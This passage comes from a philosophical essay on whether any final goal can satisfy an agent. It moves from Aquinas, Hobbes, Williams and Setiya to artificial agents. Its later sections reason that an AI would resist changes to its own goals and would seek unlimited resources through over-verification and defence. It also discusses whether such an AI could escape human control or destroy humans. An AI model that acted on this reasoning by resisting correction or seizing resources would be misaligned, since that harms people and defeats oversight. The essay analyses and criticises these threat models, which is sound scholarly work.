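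He adopts Aristotle's distinction between two kinds of wealth. People need only a fixed amount of natural riches, such as food and housing, but the desire for artificial riches, such as money, has no limit. In *Concupiscence*, his discussion of desire for what is pleasant, he adds that nobody wants an infinite amount of food. But food runs out and people get hungry again, so they can have an endless series of desires for it, each for a limited amount. A single desire that depends on reason can itself be unlimited, because people can always reason further, just as they can always add one to a number. A person can therefore want simply to be as rich as possible.

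Aquinas does not hold that whatever people desire without limit must be their last end. He considers the objection that riches must be the highest good because the desire for them never goes away. He answers that people who get rich find out how little riches satisfy them and begin to want other things, whereas those who possess the highest good come to know it better and so love it more. This is partly a claim about what rich people are like, and it seems to be true of some of them, but misers go on liking money very much.

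His main argument doesn't depend on whether people are disappointed. It goes roughly as follows.

1. A last end has to put desire completely to rest, because otherwise something would remain to be desired.
2. The object of the will is the universal good, just as the object of the intellect is universal truth.
3. So only the universal good can put the will completely to rest.
4. Every created thing has only a share of goodness, so none of them is the universal good.
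5. The universal good is found only in God, so only God can be a human being's last end.

Aquinas argues that no collection of created goods, however large, could satisfy a person, because even the whole created universe has only finite goodness.

Aquinas considers the objection that human beings are limited, so their desires can't extend to a greater good than they can take in. He replies by distinguishing the thing a person wants from the person's having it. The having is something in the person, and it is finite and created because a human soul is. The thing itself can still be infinite, just as a person can look at the sea without seeing all of it. So even on Aquinas's account, a satisfied human being is in a finite state, though he denies that this state could consist in possessing a merely finite thing.

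### From wanting any good to wanting an unlimited one

The argument depends mostly on what it means to call the universal good the object of the will. It could mean that people can want anything they see as good, while other animals are restricted to certain kinds of goods. This is plausible. It could also mean that people want a thing that contains all goodness and will be dissatisfied until they have it. This claim is much stronger and doesn't follow from the first. For example, someone who can enjoy the food of any country doesn't stay hungry until she has tried all of it.

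The comparison with the intellect doesn't help much, because it raises the same difficulty. People can understand truths about any subject, and some would like to know everything, but most of us can find out when a train leaves and be content not to know many other things.

*Man's Ultimate Purpose And Goal*, a modern defence of Aquinas's position, is unusually open about this step. It grants that every good thing contains the will's proper object to a limited extent, and then passes from "what is universal as predicate to what is universal in being". It argues that because people want real goods and not just the idea of good, the universal good must be real too. But each thing a person wants can be real without there being one thing that is all of them. A stamp collector, for example, wants real stamps and could want any stamp, but this doesn't require a universal stamp to exist.

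The same work adds the premise that a natural desire cannot be in vain, so if people naturally desire an unlimited good, one must exist. This premise is doubtful. Hunger gives some support to the idea that natural desires have objects, since it would be hard to explain why animals get hungry if no food had ever existed. But the argument needs something more like a meal after which nobody would need to eat again, and hunger doesn't show that there is one.

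A better defence might start from what happens when people notice that they lack something good. A woman who has work she likes, close friends and good health might realise that she will never learn Hungarian or see Japan, both of which seem good to her. If a rational person wants every good she knows she lacks, the woman now has two unsatisfied desires, and no finite life could free her of all such desires.

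This version is harder to answer, but it conflates two ways of being unsatisfied. She would probably accept a free trip to Japan, so in a weak sense she wants something more. That doesn't mean she is bothered by not having it, or dissatisfied with her present life. A person can prefer two weeks of holiday to one and still come back from one week entirely content. Aquinas's first premise requires a last end to remove even the weak kind of wanting. Perhaps no finite good can do this, but it is a lot to demand of a good that someone pursues for its own sake.

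Being able to want any good therefore doesn't imply that no finite good can satisfy us. To reach that conclusion, Aquinas must also assume that a will able to want any good strives for all of them. Someone who already accepts his account of human nature may find this natural, but then the conclusion rests on that account instead of the argument.

### Hobbes on felicity

Thomas Hobbes agreed that desire never comes to rest and concluded that there is no last end. In chapter 11 of *Leviathan* (1651), he rejected the greatest good of "the old moral philosophers" and wrote that a man whose desires had ended could no more live than one whose senses had stopped. He described happiness, which he called "felicity", as a continual progress of desire from one object to another, in which getting one thing is only the way to the next.

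Hobbes can allow that people want each object for its own sake as well as a means to the next, just as a traveller can enjoy each town for its own sake and also use it as a base for reaching the next one. If people wanted each object *only* as a means to the next, the regress argument would apply to his view, and it would be unclear why anyone wanted any of them.

His remark about the man whose desires have ended also seems too quick, because an end of *unsatisfied* desires needn't mean an end of activity or concern. Aquinas holds in *Concupiscence* that an absent good causes desire, while a present one causes pleasure and brings the appetite to rest. Two old friends talking over dinner are not trying to get each other's company, because they already have it. But they are not close to death, and they would mind having to leave.

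Hobbes is more persuasive about why people accumulate things. He attributes to all mankind "a perpetual and restless desire of power after power", which ends only in death. Even a person who would be content with moderate power may seek more, because he can't otherwise be sure of keeping the means to live well that he already has.

Uncertainty is a serious problem for Aristotle's claim that the end limits the means. Take a household that needs ten sacks of grain a year. If it could be certain of ten, it would have no use for an eleventh. But harvests fail and grain rots, so it would be prudent to store twenty. The larger store might attract thieves, so the household also wants a wall, and perhaps some armed neighbours who owe it a favour. Each precaution makes a shortage less likely but not impossible. The household's end is still ten sacks a year, but no definite amount of property is enough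 to secure it.

Aristotle could reply that precautions require sacrifices. At some point the family would spend so much time building walls that it no longer lived well, and it would then have a reason to stop, because the grain was for the sake of a good life. This is a good reply as long as precautions require the household to give up something it cares about. It is weaker for someone very powerful, who can take another precaution without giving up anything else.

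### Grisez and Finnis on a fulfilment that includes many goods

Some Catholic philosophers have argued that Aquinas was wrong about the last end even by his own standards. In *The True Ultimate End of Human Beings*, Grisez (2008) agrees with him that people always act for some ultimate end, but thinks he wrongly assumed that this end must leave nothing more to desire.

One of Grisez's arguments concerns infants who die without baptism. Aquinas held that their souls know God exists, that anyone who knows this naturally wants to know what God is, and that these souls never find out. Yet he held that they are not sad and rejoice in the natural goods they have. Grisez infers that they are content despite having a natural desire they know is unfulfilled. If this is possible, a will that can desire God doesn't have to be unhappy without the vision of God.

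Aquinas taught that souls in heaven who see God are perfectly happy even before the resurrection, but he also thought that getting their bodies back would add to their well-being. He made a similar claim about the company of friends. As Grisez points out, nothing can improve a happiness that is already perfect. The saints also seem to have desires while they see God, because Catholics ask them to pray for people on earth and believe that they do.

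A defender of Aquinas might say that the saints want these things for other people and lack nothing themselves. Grisez replies that they still desire something, which Aquinas's definition excludes. Most of these arguments rely on religious doctrines that many readers don't accept, so they work best as tests of whether Aquinas's position is consistent. In the case of the body, it is hard to see how he could keep both of his claims.

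On Grisez's account, the will's object is any and every good, and human beings keep developing new ways of being fulfilled, so they never have to be satisfied with what they already have. He thinks they can still pursue an ultimate end without supposing that it will ever be realised so fully that they want nothing more. Grisez keeps the plausible part of Aquinas's premise, that people can want any good, but drops the demand for complete rest.

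The end Grisez proposes is "integral communal fulfillment", which consists of divine good and the flourishing of created persons. Flourishing includes life and health, skilful work and play, knowledge, friendship, marriage, inner harmony, and harmony with God. No one can bring all of this about, but people can contribute to it. Someone who helps eradicate an infectious disease can intend the health of everybody in the world, even if he vaccinates only a few villages. Grisez thinks the blessed in heaven will go on desiring and acting, and that their joy will increase forever.

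Joy that always increases could still approach a ceiling, as the value of paperclips did in one of the examples above. Grisez doesn't say whether he has this in mind or joy that grows without limit. Either way, the created part of the end he describes is never finished and never infinite at any particular time.

Finnis had defended a closely related view in 1985. He thought the last end was "integral human fulfilment", a combination of many goods that includes the vision of God but also friendship and bodily life. In *Practical Reasoning, Human Goods and the End of Man*, he gives a subtler reason than Aquinas's for thinking that no single human good is enough. After achieving something worthwhile, a person can always ask whether her situation is now *fully* satisfactory. The question makes sense even if she has no idea what a fully satisfactory life would be like. Asking it reminds her that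 the good she has achieved isn't everything, but also gives her a further reason to value that good, as part of whatever would be fully satisfactory.

Finnis thinks a good can be final even if we can ask this question about it. Understanding a proof or spending time with a friend can be worth having for its own sake and need no further reason, even if it leaves out other goods. He thinks complete fulfilment is an ideal that guides choice, not a goal anyone can attain in this life, and that only faith gives grounds for expecting anyone to reach it.

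Here he and the later Grisez disagree. Grisez, too, had once treated integral human fulfilment as an ideal, something that good people wish for all human beings, past, present and future. By 2008 he wanted an end that people could intend, so he left out created persons whom we can neither affect nor cooperate with, and added God and any other intelligent creatures we might meet. Like Aristotle, who stopped at fellow citizens, Grisez had to limit whose good the end included so that a person could act for it.

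### What would be left to want in an endless life

Most people die with plenty left undone, so it seldom matters whether they could run out of things to want. In his 1973 essay *The Makropulos Case*, the British philosopher Bernard Williams discussed someone who might, a character in a play by Karel Čapek named Elina Makropulos. She has taken an elixir of life and has been 42 for three hundred years. She is bored, cold and indifferent to everything, and in the end she refuses another dose and dies.

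Williams argued that people have "categorical" desires, which are not conditional on being alive and so give them a reason to go on living. A novelist may want to stay alive to finish her book, for example, but a desire to eat well for as long as one lives is no reason to live longer. Williams thought that death is bad for people who have categorical desires, but that in an endless life these desires would eventually run out.

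Williams poses a dilemma. If Elina's character stays the same, only so many things can interest a person like her, and she will eventually have done them all, or at least every kind of them. If her character changes enough to keep her interested, it is unclear why she should look forward to a future enjoyed by someone whose aims mean nothing to her now. Williams said that only something that made boredom unthinkable would be enough for eternity, and he doubted that anything could.

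The philosopher John Martin Fischer replied in *Why Immortality Is Not So Bad* (1994) by distinguishing self-exhausting pleasures from repeatable ones. Someone who is afraid of heights might climb a mountain just to prove to himself that he can, and have no wish to climb it again. But people go back to good food, sex and music over and over if they leave some time in between. If an endless life had enough repeatable pleasures, suitably spread out, a person with a fixed character might never tire of it.

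Aquinas's account of natural desires helps explain how this could work. Dinner satisfies hunger, and by the next evening the hunger has come back. Someone who has eaten 10,000 dinners can still enjoy the next one, because the desire is new each time even though its object is of the same kind. Williams could fairly answer that hunger isn't a categorical desire, but it seems possible to want to be alive next spring partly because there will be music and friends then. If so, repeatable pleasures can support categorical desires.

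Fischer also objected to Williams's demand that boredom be unthinkable in an endless life. An ordinary life can be worth living even if it includes some dull weeks, so it is odd to require an endless life to have none. The same reply applies to Aquinas's similar requirement that a last end leave nothing to desire, because a good can be well worth pursuing without ruling out every kind of dissatisfaction.

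Elina's case is also weak evidence about immortality in general. She has to keep changing her name and she outlives everyone she is close to, which would depress most people even in a much shorter life. But Fischer's view is untested too. Some pleasures that seem repeatable over eighty years might stop being enjoyable over eight thousand, especially for someone who remembered every earlier occasion. Fischer shows that a fixed character and endless time don't by themselves guarantee boredom, but he doesn't show that any actual person would escape it.

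### Activities that nothing completes

Some goods might also last because they are activities that don't have to end. In the ninth book of the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle uses verb tenses to distinguish processes that aim at an endpoint from activities that are complete at every moment. Someone who is building a house hasn't yet built it, but anyone who is seeing something has already seen it. Building has to stop when the house is finished, while seeing can continue because it has no such endpoint.

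Aristotle puts living well and being happy among the activities that are complete at every moment. So on his view a person has the highest good while she is living well, rather than working towards it and possessing it afterwards, and living well for another hour doesn't use any of it up. This fits a little awkwardly with his remark that a single day can't make a person happy. Perhaps he means that each moment of living well is complete as an activity, but that we call someone happy only if she has lived well for long enough.

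In *The Midlife Crisis* (2014), the philosopher Kieran Setiya uses a version of this distinction to explain why successful people sometimes find their lives empty. He calls an activity "telic" if it aims at a final state in which it is finished, such as getting married or earning a raise, and "atelic" if it does not. Walking home is telic, while going for a walk is atelic. (Aristotle himself classed walking as a process, presumably because he was thinking of walking from one place to another.)

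Setiya thinks that a life devoted to telic activities has a structural flaw. Ferrero's *Agency, Time, and Absurdity* summarises the flaw this way: once we achieve a goal, it can no longer guide us. A person who completes a project loses something that gave his days meaning and has to look for a replacement. John Stuart Mill, whose breakdown Setiya discusses, had something like this experience at twenty, when he asked himself whether he would be happy if all the social reforms he was working for came about at once, and realised that he would not.

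Arthur Schopenhauer concluded more generally that people suffer from wanting what they lack and then get bored when they have it. Setiya, in *How Schopenhauer's Thought Can Illuminate a Midlife Crisis*, replies that this overlooks atelic activities, such as listening to music or being a parent. A person who enjoys listening to music has what she wants while she listens, so she doesn't suffer from lacking it, and listening doesn't use up her reason to listen again tomorrow.

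An atelic activity is therefore a third possibility, besides a goal that someone completes and an infinite good. Suppose each evening of music is worth 1 to the listener. No evening is worth infinitely much, and no number of evenings would finish the activity of listening to music. If she just wants tonight to be a good evening, tonight's value can't exceed 1, however long she lives. If she wants as many such evenings as possible, the total has no upper limit, but this is because she is now adding up evenings, which the activity itself doesn't require.

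It is less clear that Setiya's distinction helps with boredom. An activity that nothing completes, such as listening to music, can still become tedious if it goes on long enough. Williams was worried that a person would lose interest, which can happen even if, as Setiya's distinction shows, the end never runs out. To answer Williams, we also need Fischer's claim that interest in some things keeps coming back.

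Setiya doesn't tell people to give up their projects, but his advice about how to pursue them raises another difficulty. *The Meaning of Life; or, How to Avoid the Midlife Crisis*, a summary of his paper, quotes him as recommending that we solve a problem "in order to be at work", and take on a project with friends in order to spend time with them. This seems right for a game of chess or a walking holiday, but wrong for a surgeon, who ought to care more about whether her patient recovers than about spending her day operating. The patient's recovery is still valuable after the operation, even though it no longer gives her anything to do. Like the man restoring his boat, she can value both the result and the work.

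None of this meets Aquinas's requirement that a final good leave nothing further to desire. Someone who listens to music every evening may also want to see Japan. But the music still gives her something finite to want for its own sake for as long as she lives, even if she lives forever.

Her want may be modest on any one evening, but Hobbes's problem returns if she also wants to be sure of every later evening. She will need a quiet house, working ears and someone to play the music, next year and in a thousand years, and no fixed amount of money or power would guarantee them.

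## Whether an artificial agent can hold any final goal, and keep it

Aquinas and his critics argued about beings who already want many things, whereas an artificial agent may want only what its makers intended, or something they never intended. If a capable agent can have any final goal, it can have a finite one, such as making exactly one million paperclips. But a finite goal would be of little use to the agent's makers if the agent dropped it as it became more capable.

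### What the orthogonality thesis claims

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. It is a claim about which agents are possible. "Intelligence" here means only how effectively an agent achieves its goals in a wide range of situations, so Armstrong suggests in *General Purpose Intelligence* that "efficiency" might be a better word. A wise person who never gets anything done would not be very intelligent in this sense.

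Armstrong admits that the thesis is false if taken literally. An agent that wants to be much less efficient won't stay intelligent for long, and an agent can't function if describing its goal would take five planets' worth of material. He therefore defends a restricted version, in which highly intelligent agents can exist with more or less any final goal that isn't unmanageably complex and doesn't refer to the agent's own intelligence. The paperclip goals all seem to meet these conditions.

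One of his arguments uses AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal agent that maximises whatever reward signal it receives. No computer could run AIXI, but suppose an agent like it wanted some goal achieved and set out to design a machine that could exist in our world and would pursue that goal. If the design worked, a machine with that goal would be possible. So someone who denies the thesis has to say that for some goals even this designer would fail, and so would a highly motivated human society with a million years to work on the problem. The argument shows how much a critic has to deny rather than proving the thesis, but it is fairly convincing for a goal as simple as making paperclips.

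Armstrong also argues from the variety of human motives. People have been saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and the things they do for money are even more varied. An employee may spend years on a product that doesn't interest him, just for the salary. If one program contained something like the employee and something like the employer, the program as a whole would pursue the employer's goal, which could be anything the employer could measure.

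Some philosophers think that a sufficiently rational agent would have to be moral. Armstrong mentions Alan Gewirth, who argued that every agent must respect the rights of other agents to freedom and well-being. Armstrong replies that if this were true of every superintelligent system people could build, designers with other aims would always fail, even if they knew about the problem and did everything they could to avoid it. He repeats an online commenter's question about how good a chess computer would have to be before it started feeding the hungry. But he accepts that his reply works less well against the weaker claim that *some* kinds of goals are impossible, and he doesn't claim to have proved the thesis for agents that people could actually build.

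### Where the thesis conflicts with Aquinas

Aquinas held that a being with an intellect also has a will, and that the will is directed at good in general. A being that understands what is good is therefore at least able to want it. The orthogonality thesis denies this. According to the thesis, an agent could know exactly why people value music and friendship, and predict what they would give up for them, but still want nothing except paperclips.

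Aquinas could accept part of this. He thought people often look for their complete good in the wrong place, for example in riches, so he might describe the agent as making an unusual mistake of the same kind. But he would expect an agent that wanted exactly one million paperclips and got them to be disappointed, because it would still have something left to desire. On Armstrong's view it might have nothing left to desire, because intelligence doesn't supply any further desire. A machine could then have a finite last end even if Aquinas was right that human beings cannot.

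This doesn't refute Aquinas, who would probably have denied that a machine has an intellect or a will. He might have compared the machine to an arrow, which reaches its target because an archer aims it.

### From possible goals to likely ones

We can't infer from the orthogonality thesis which goals AI systems will probably have, because the thesis is only about which goals are possible. As Armstrong points out, a particular team will build each system, and that team's methods and aims will probably focus on a small part of the space of possible goals. He thinks the thesis is useful to designers mainly as a warning that high intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals.

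*A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that people defend a weak claim about what is possible and then rely on a much stronger one, that intelligence and motivation are almost unrelated in practice. The stronger claim would make a hostile AI seem more likely than the arguments for the weaker claim justify. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) relies on a more modest version, that training a very capable system doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare. This modest version is enough to justify caution, but we need other evidence to estimate the danger.

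*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) objects that separating intelligence from values is highly unrealistic. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved in organisms that had to survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to doubt that animals ever had intelligence before they had values. But it shows only that evolved intelligence comes with *some* values, and a system that people train to do office work has a very different history from an animal that had to find food.

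### Why an agent would keep its goal

An agent that can choose its actions might also be able to choose its goals, for instance by rewriting its own program. Bostrom and Omohundro expect that it would usually keep its final goal. The agent judges every action by its current goal, including changing that goal, and it is less likely to achieve a goal it no longer has.

Totschnig (2020), in *Fully Autonomous AI*, calls this the finality argument. In his second version of it, an agent has a reason to change its final goal only if the change serves a higher goal, and no goal ranks higher than a final goal. This is close to the regress argument of Aristotle and Aquinas. If an agent doesn't want its last end for the sake of any further end, then no further end can give it a reason to want something else instead.

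Suppose an agent's only goal is to have exactly one million paperclips. It assigns a utility of 1 to that outcome and 0 to any other number, and it is 99% sure of succeeding. Someone offers it a program that would change its goal to having as many paperclips as possible. If the agent accepts, its later self will go on past a million, and the chance of ending up with exactly a million might fall to one in a thousand. The expected utility is therefore 0.99 for refusing and 0.001 for accepting, so the agent refuses. Even if it knows that its later self would make a billion paperclips and be very pleased with them, this doesn't count in favour of the swap, because the agent doesn't yet have the goal that makes a billion better than a million.

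The result reverses if the agent wants *at least* one million paperclips. Its later self would still pass a million on the way to a billion, and might be a little more determined, raising the chance of success to 99.5%. Accepting is now worth 0.995 and refusing 0.99. The agent is indifferent to the other 999 million paperclips, so the higher chance of success gives it a reason to replace its finite goal with an unbounded one.

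The opposite swap is less attractive. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and expects to make a billion would lose nearly all of them if it came to want only a million. It would agree only in return for something better, such as a reliable promise of two billion paperclips from someone else.

The argument shows only that an agent will protect its goal when keeping the goal helps to achieve it. An agent that cares only about how many paperclips exist at midnight tonight has no reason to mind what it will want tomorrow. The argument also covers only changes that the agent chooses. Its makers or an accident may change its goal regardless of what it prefers.

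### Whether better understanding could change the goal

People sometimes change what they live for. A woman devoted to a political cause may leave it to devote herself to her family. Totschnig reports that defenders of the finality argument have a reply: evolution left human beings with a jumble of motives, so such people never had a truly final goal. He thinks this is right in some cases, but he also thinks the argument leaves out two ways in which an agent's goal depends on its understanding of the world.

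One difficulty is that an agent has to interpret its goal. An object shaped like a paperclip may not count as one if there is no paper left to clip and nobody to clip it. More precise definitions help only up to a point. The definition of a metre uses the terms "light", "vacuum" and "second", which belong to scientific theories that might turn out to be wrong. Someone ordered today to collect phlogiston, a substance that chemists once thought burning things gave off, would have to decide what the order now meant. Totschnig notes that Bostrom himself allows that an AI might go through something like a scientific revolution and find that its earlier ideas about value were confused.

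This is a real difficulty for finite goals too. An agent with the goal of making exactly one million paperclips may keep the number but change its understanding of what counts as a paperclip. If simulated paperclips count, it might finish in a few seconds. If only useful ones count, it may have to replace paperclips it has already made. But Totschnig's point doesn't support his conclusion that the fear of a paperclip AI is unfounded. If nobody can predict how an AI will come to understand its goal, the new interpretation might be harmless or worse than the old one.

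The other way concerns whether the agent thinks its goal is valid. Totschnig argues that a general AI would know what goals are, and so would know that a goal has force only if some value or principle supports it. It would then adopt only goals that seemed valid by the values it recognised. He regards this argument as incontrovertible, but he confuses what justifies a goal with what moves an agent to pursue it. A man may know that he supports his football team only because he grew up near the stadium, and that no principle makes it better than any other team, but still want it to win. An AI might be unable to keep pursuing its goal after learning where the goal came from, but Totschnig would need a further argument to show this.

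Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, argues that an agent with a goal of any real complexity will have to learn what the goal is. Even "maximise paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips so flimsy that they snap, and nobody could answer every such question in advance. But learning requires a standard of correctness, and whatever standard the agent used would seem to be its real final goal. Petersen calls this problem Hume's dilemma.

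Petersen's answer is that the standard is coherence, which means roughly that the agent's beliefs and possible goals should fit together and support each other. For example, Ebenezer Scrooge comes to prefer company to money, and it is hard to say whether he has found a new final goal or just a better way to be happy. Petersen thinks there is often no sharp line between the two. Working out a vague final goal is a kind of reasoning, and he thinks ethics can play a part in it.

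He then argues that a coherent agent must treat its future selves, and any successors it builds, as continuing its own project. By the same logic, it must see itself as continuing the project of its designers, who wanted useful paperclips and did not want them to cover the planet. The designers' goals are connected to other people's, so an agent that tried to fit them all together would be doing something very like ethics.

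The step back to the designers is the weakest one. An agent wants its successors to share its goal because it wants the goal achieved, which gives it no reason to adopt its predecessors' goals. A farmer's daughter may understand exactly why he wants her to take over the farm without wanting to farm. If the agent already wanted to do what its designers meant, it would study their intentions, but its makers would have had to give it that goal. Petersen grants that his argument might not apply to a simple goal, such as producing objects of a stated alloy, shape and size, and he puts the chance that superintelligent systems would automatically be ethical at about 30%.

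Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, object to combining the orthogonality thesis with the claim that superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect and would be out of human control. They argue that a system would need *general* intelligence to escape human control, including the ability to step back and reflect on its goals. But they find the orthogonality thesis plausible only for *instrumental* intelligence, which finds means to ends that the agent takes for granted. The combined argument is therefore invalid if "intelligence" changes meaning between the two premises, and has at least one false premise if it doesn't.

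Müller and Cannon are right that both premises must use "intelligence" in the same sense. But an agent might be able to reflect on its goals without being disposed to change them. Armstrong defines a superhuman AI as one that is better than the best human at all or nearly all tasks, so it would presumably write excellent moral philosophy. If its final goal were paperclips, it might do so only because readers would give it paperclips. They could answer that an agent that sees what it ought to do and ignores it isn't fully intelligent. But then "intelligent" would mean more than able to get results, and it is hard to see why a system would need that extra quality to escape human control. Müller and Cannon also accept that instrumental AI could cause very significant damage if people designed or used it badly.

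### Whether competition favours some goals

In 2026, the dispute moved to which goals would survive competition. In *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, posted on the online forum LessWrong, the writer lumpenspace grants that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is possible and that intelligence doesn't make an agent moral. But the essay argues against expecting an AI that reflects and improves itself to stay attached to a crude goal it happened to pick up in training.

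According to lumpenspace, keeping such a goal puts an agent at a disadvantage. The agent has to keep working out what "paperclip" refers to as its understanding of physics changes, and it has to reject changes to its motives that would make it more adaptable. Rivals that valued intelligence for its own sake would not have to do either, and lumpenspace thinks they would win in the long run. Lumpenspace takes this idea from the philosopher Nick Land, who thinks that what others call instrumental drives, such as gathering resources and becoming more capable, become agents' final goals.

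Several readers answered that this wasn't an objection to the orthogonality thesis, because nobody had claimed that competition would produce every goal equally often. Others asked what valuing intelligence would mean, since there are endless ways to become more intelligent. One commenter pointed to ants, which do very well without being clever, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-changing agents might beat a few sophisticated ones.

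The readers were right about the original thesis, but the claim about competition is interesting on its own. Its main difficulty is that competition selects for what agents do, whatever their reasons. A paperclip maximiser that spent a billion years gathering resources and getting smarter before it made any paperclips would compete about as well as an agent that valued those things for their own sake. The only difference would be the extra work of keeping track of what a paperclip is, which lumpenspace doesn't estimate and which might be tiny. An agent might also defeat all its rivals early and face no more competition. Lumpenspace calls this the real crux, and replies that staying in control forever would also take a great deal of intelligence. But an agent could again value that intelligence only as a means. Lumpenspace says the view would be less plausible if increasingly capable models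 kept their literal training targets even as their understanding of the world changed greatly.

Competition seems a greater threat to finite goals than to crude ones. An agent that makes a million paperclips and stops has kept its goal, but it leaves everything else to agents that want more, and they may eventually hold most of the resources.

### AI systems as artefacts

Fourie (2025), in *An Aristotelian Ontology of Instrumental Goals*, uses Aristotle to ask what kind of thing an AI's instrumental goals are. Aristotle distinguished natural things, which have a source of change within themselves, as an acorn does when it grows into an oak, from artefacts, which do not. Wood has no tendency to become a bed, and a bed is for sleeping on only because a carpenter made it for that. Fourie treats advanced AI systems as complex artefacts whose ends people impose through design, training and deployment.

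Instrumental goals then follow by what Aristotle called hypothetical necessity, which is what must be the case if some end is to come about. Bricks and beams, or something like them, are necessary only if there is to be a house. Similarly, if designers reward an AI system for planning far ahead and then place it where resources are scarce, it may need to acquire resources to achieve its end, even though nobody told it to. Fourie adds that other instrumental goals may arise by accident, when a training method, a user's request and a piece of infrastructure combine in a way no one foresaw. This is like the chance meeting with the debtor in Aristotle's example.

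Fourie concludes that people should manage instrumental goals instead of trying to eliminate them as if they were software bugs. One of his suggestions is to limit how far ahead a system plans, which would reduce its need for resources and self-preservation. This follows from the account, because if instrumental goals depend on an end, a time span and an environment, changing any of these may change what the system needs.

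Hypothetical necessity explains why a house needs bricks, but not how the builder comes to get them. An AI system that acquires resources does the builder's job itself, so to explain its behavior we must add that it can find out what its end requires and act on what it finds. Because it chooses its own means, such a system is more like Aristotle's imagined wood with the art of shipbuilding in it than like a bed.

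It is also unclear whether people impose a goal that emerges in training. The agent that learned to go to the coin's old location got that goal from training, but its designers didn't intend it. The account doesn't fit this agent if "imposed" means "intended by the makers". If it means only "caused from outside", the account fits, but then it also fits a sheepdog, whose urge to herd comes partly from generations of breeders and is still part of the dog's nature.

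Fourie could give up the claim that all of an AI's ends are imposed and keep most of the rest of the argument. Hypothetical necessity works the same way wherever an end comes from, so what a trained system needs depends on the goal it learned. But hypothetical necessity explains less than it may seem to, because many things that would help an agent are not strictly necessary. Filling an order for 32 paperclips requires some wire and a way of bending it, but not a second factory, even though a second factory might make it slightly more likely that the order gets filled.

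## Why an agent with a finite goal may never stop

A second factory makes very little difference to an order for 32 paperclips, but an agent that maximises expected utility acts on any difference, however small. Bostrom built an argument on this in *Superintelligence* (2014). Suppose someone worried about an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible tells it to make exactly one million instead. The AI makes them, but it can't be completely certain that it has. It may have miscounted, its memories may be false, or it may have hallucinated making them. Building better instruments and counting again would make success slightly more likely, so the AI carries on, using more and more equipment. This is over-verification, which means spending ever more resources to become surer of having achieved a completable goal.

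### What another check is worth

Suppose an agent assigns utility 1 to success and 0 to failure, and is 99.9% sure that it has succeeded. Each further round of checking halves the remaining doubt. The first round adds 0.0005 to the probability of success, the second 0.00025, the third 0.000125 and the fourth 0.0000625. If checking doesn't reduce utility, every round is worth doing and the agent never stops. If each round reduces utility by 0.0001, the first three still produce a net gain but the fourth doesn't, so the agent stops after three.

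In general, the agent continues as long as

$$\Delta p \times V > c$$

where Δ*p* is the gain in the probability of success from one more round, *V* is the value of success, and *c* is the cost of the round.

Lower costs add relatively few rounds. If each round cost a hundred times less, the agent would stop after nine rounds instead of three. But even a few rounds can use up a great deal of the world's resources, because later rounds may need far more equipment than earlier ones. If the first round takes one camera and each later round takes ten times as many as the one before, the ninth takes a hundred million.

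The example also assumes that the agent can fix any mistakes it finds. Counting again makes it more likely that there are a million paperclips only because an agent that finds 999,999 can make another one. If the agent couldn't fix mistakes, it would have no reason to check, even if checking took no time or resources, because it cares about how many paperclips there are, not how sure it is.

Some rounds of checking would also probably not halve the agent's doubt. More cameras help with miscounting, but an agent that is hallucinating its paperclips may hallucinate the cameras too, so checking may be unable to remove some of its doubt. This weakens Bostrom's argument a little, though perhaps not by much, since an agent with nothing else to do could always look for a kind of check it hasn't tried.

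However long the agent goes on, all the remaining rounds together can't add more than 0.001 to the value it expects. An agent that wants as many paperclips as possible is in a different position, because its next million is worth as much as its first. The agent with the finite goal has almost nothing left to gain, and it keeps going only if it has even less to lose. (An agent that settled for "good enough" could stop at 99.9%, but it wouldn't be maximising expected utility.)

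### Three routes to unlimited resource use

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares treat uncertainty as one of three ways an AI could end up wanting all the resources it can reach. In *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they begin with satiable preferences, which stop affecting an agent's choices once it has enough of something. A diver whose air supply fails will fight to reach the surface, but people with enough oxygen don't stockpile it. A preference for making the world better is much harder to satisfy, and nothing satisfies the combined preferences of someone who has both.

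An AI with many satiable preferences and one insatiable one would spend whatever was left over after satisfying the others on the insatiable one. Yudkowsky and Soares add that the messier an AI's goals are, the more likely that at least one is insatiable. If an AI has ten preferences and each independently has a 10% chance of being insatiable, the chance that at least one is insatiable is about 65%.

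An insatiable preference can still be too weak to override an agent's other preferences. Suppose an AI values an intact forest at 1 and always wants more paperclips. If the total value of paperclips rises toward a ceiling of 0.1 as their number grows, the AI will never cut down the forest to make more. If each paperclip is worth a millionth and there is no ceiling, it will cut down the forest whenever doing so yields more than a million extra paperclips.

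Having many preferences also makes it more likely that one of them counts against taking everything, as a wish to preserve the forest does. But that preference has to be strong enough to outweigh what the AI would gain, while even a very weak insatiable preference is enough to make the AI take everything if nothing opposes it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to chimpanzees, which are endangered even though many people care about them, because people also want land and wood.

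The second reason an agent may never stop is that it remains uncertain whether it has reached its goal. Even an AI that wanted only to paint one particular car red could spend extra energy on becoming more certain that the car was red. This argument is also Bostrom's, and it depends on the same comparison of benefits with drawbacks.

The third route is defence. The AI might build defences around the car so that nobody could ever paint it blue, or gather matter to hold off aliens who might arrive in millions of years. This seems the strongest of the three routes for a goal with no end date, because the risk to the car accumulates over time. If something has a one in ten thousand chance of ruining the car each year, the chance that it will do so within ten thousand years is about 63%. An agent that wants the car to stay red forever therefore has a lot to gain from protecting it, even if it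 is certain that the car is red today.

But this route depends on when the goal must be met. If the AI wants the car to be red at noon today, it has no reason to defend the car's color in the afternoon.

A finite goal may also be very large. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that an AI could be fully satisfied with one solar system and still be a disaster for the people who live in it. It might see humans as a threat because they could build a rival AI, or it might destroy them incidentally because its work started on Earth.

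### Whether extra resources are free

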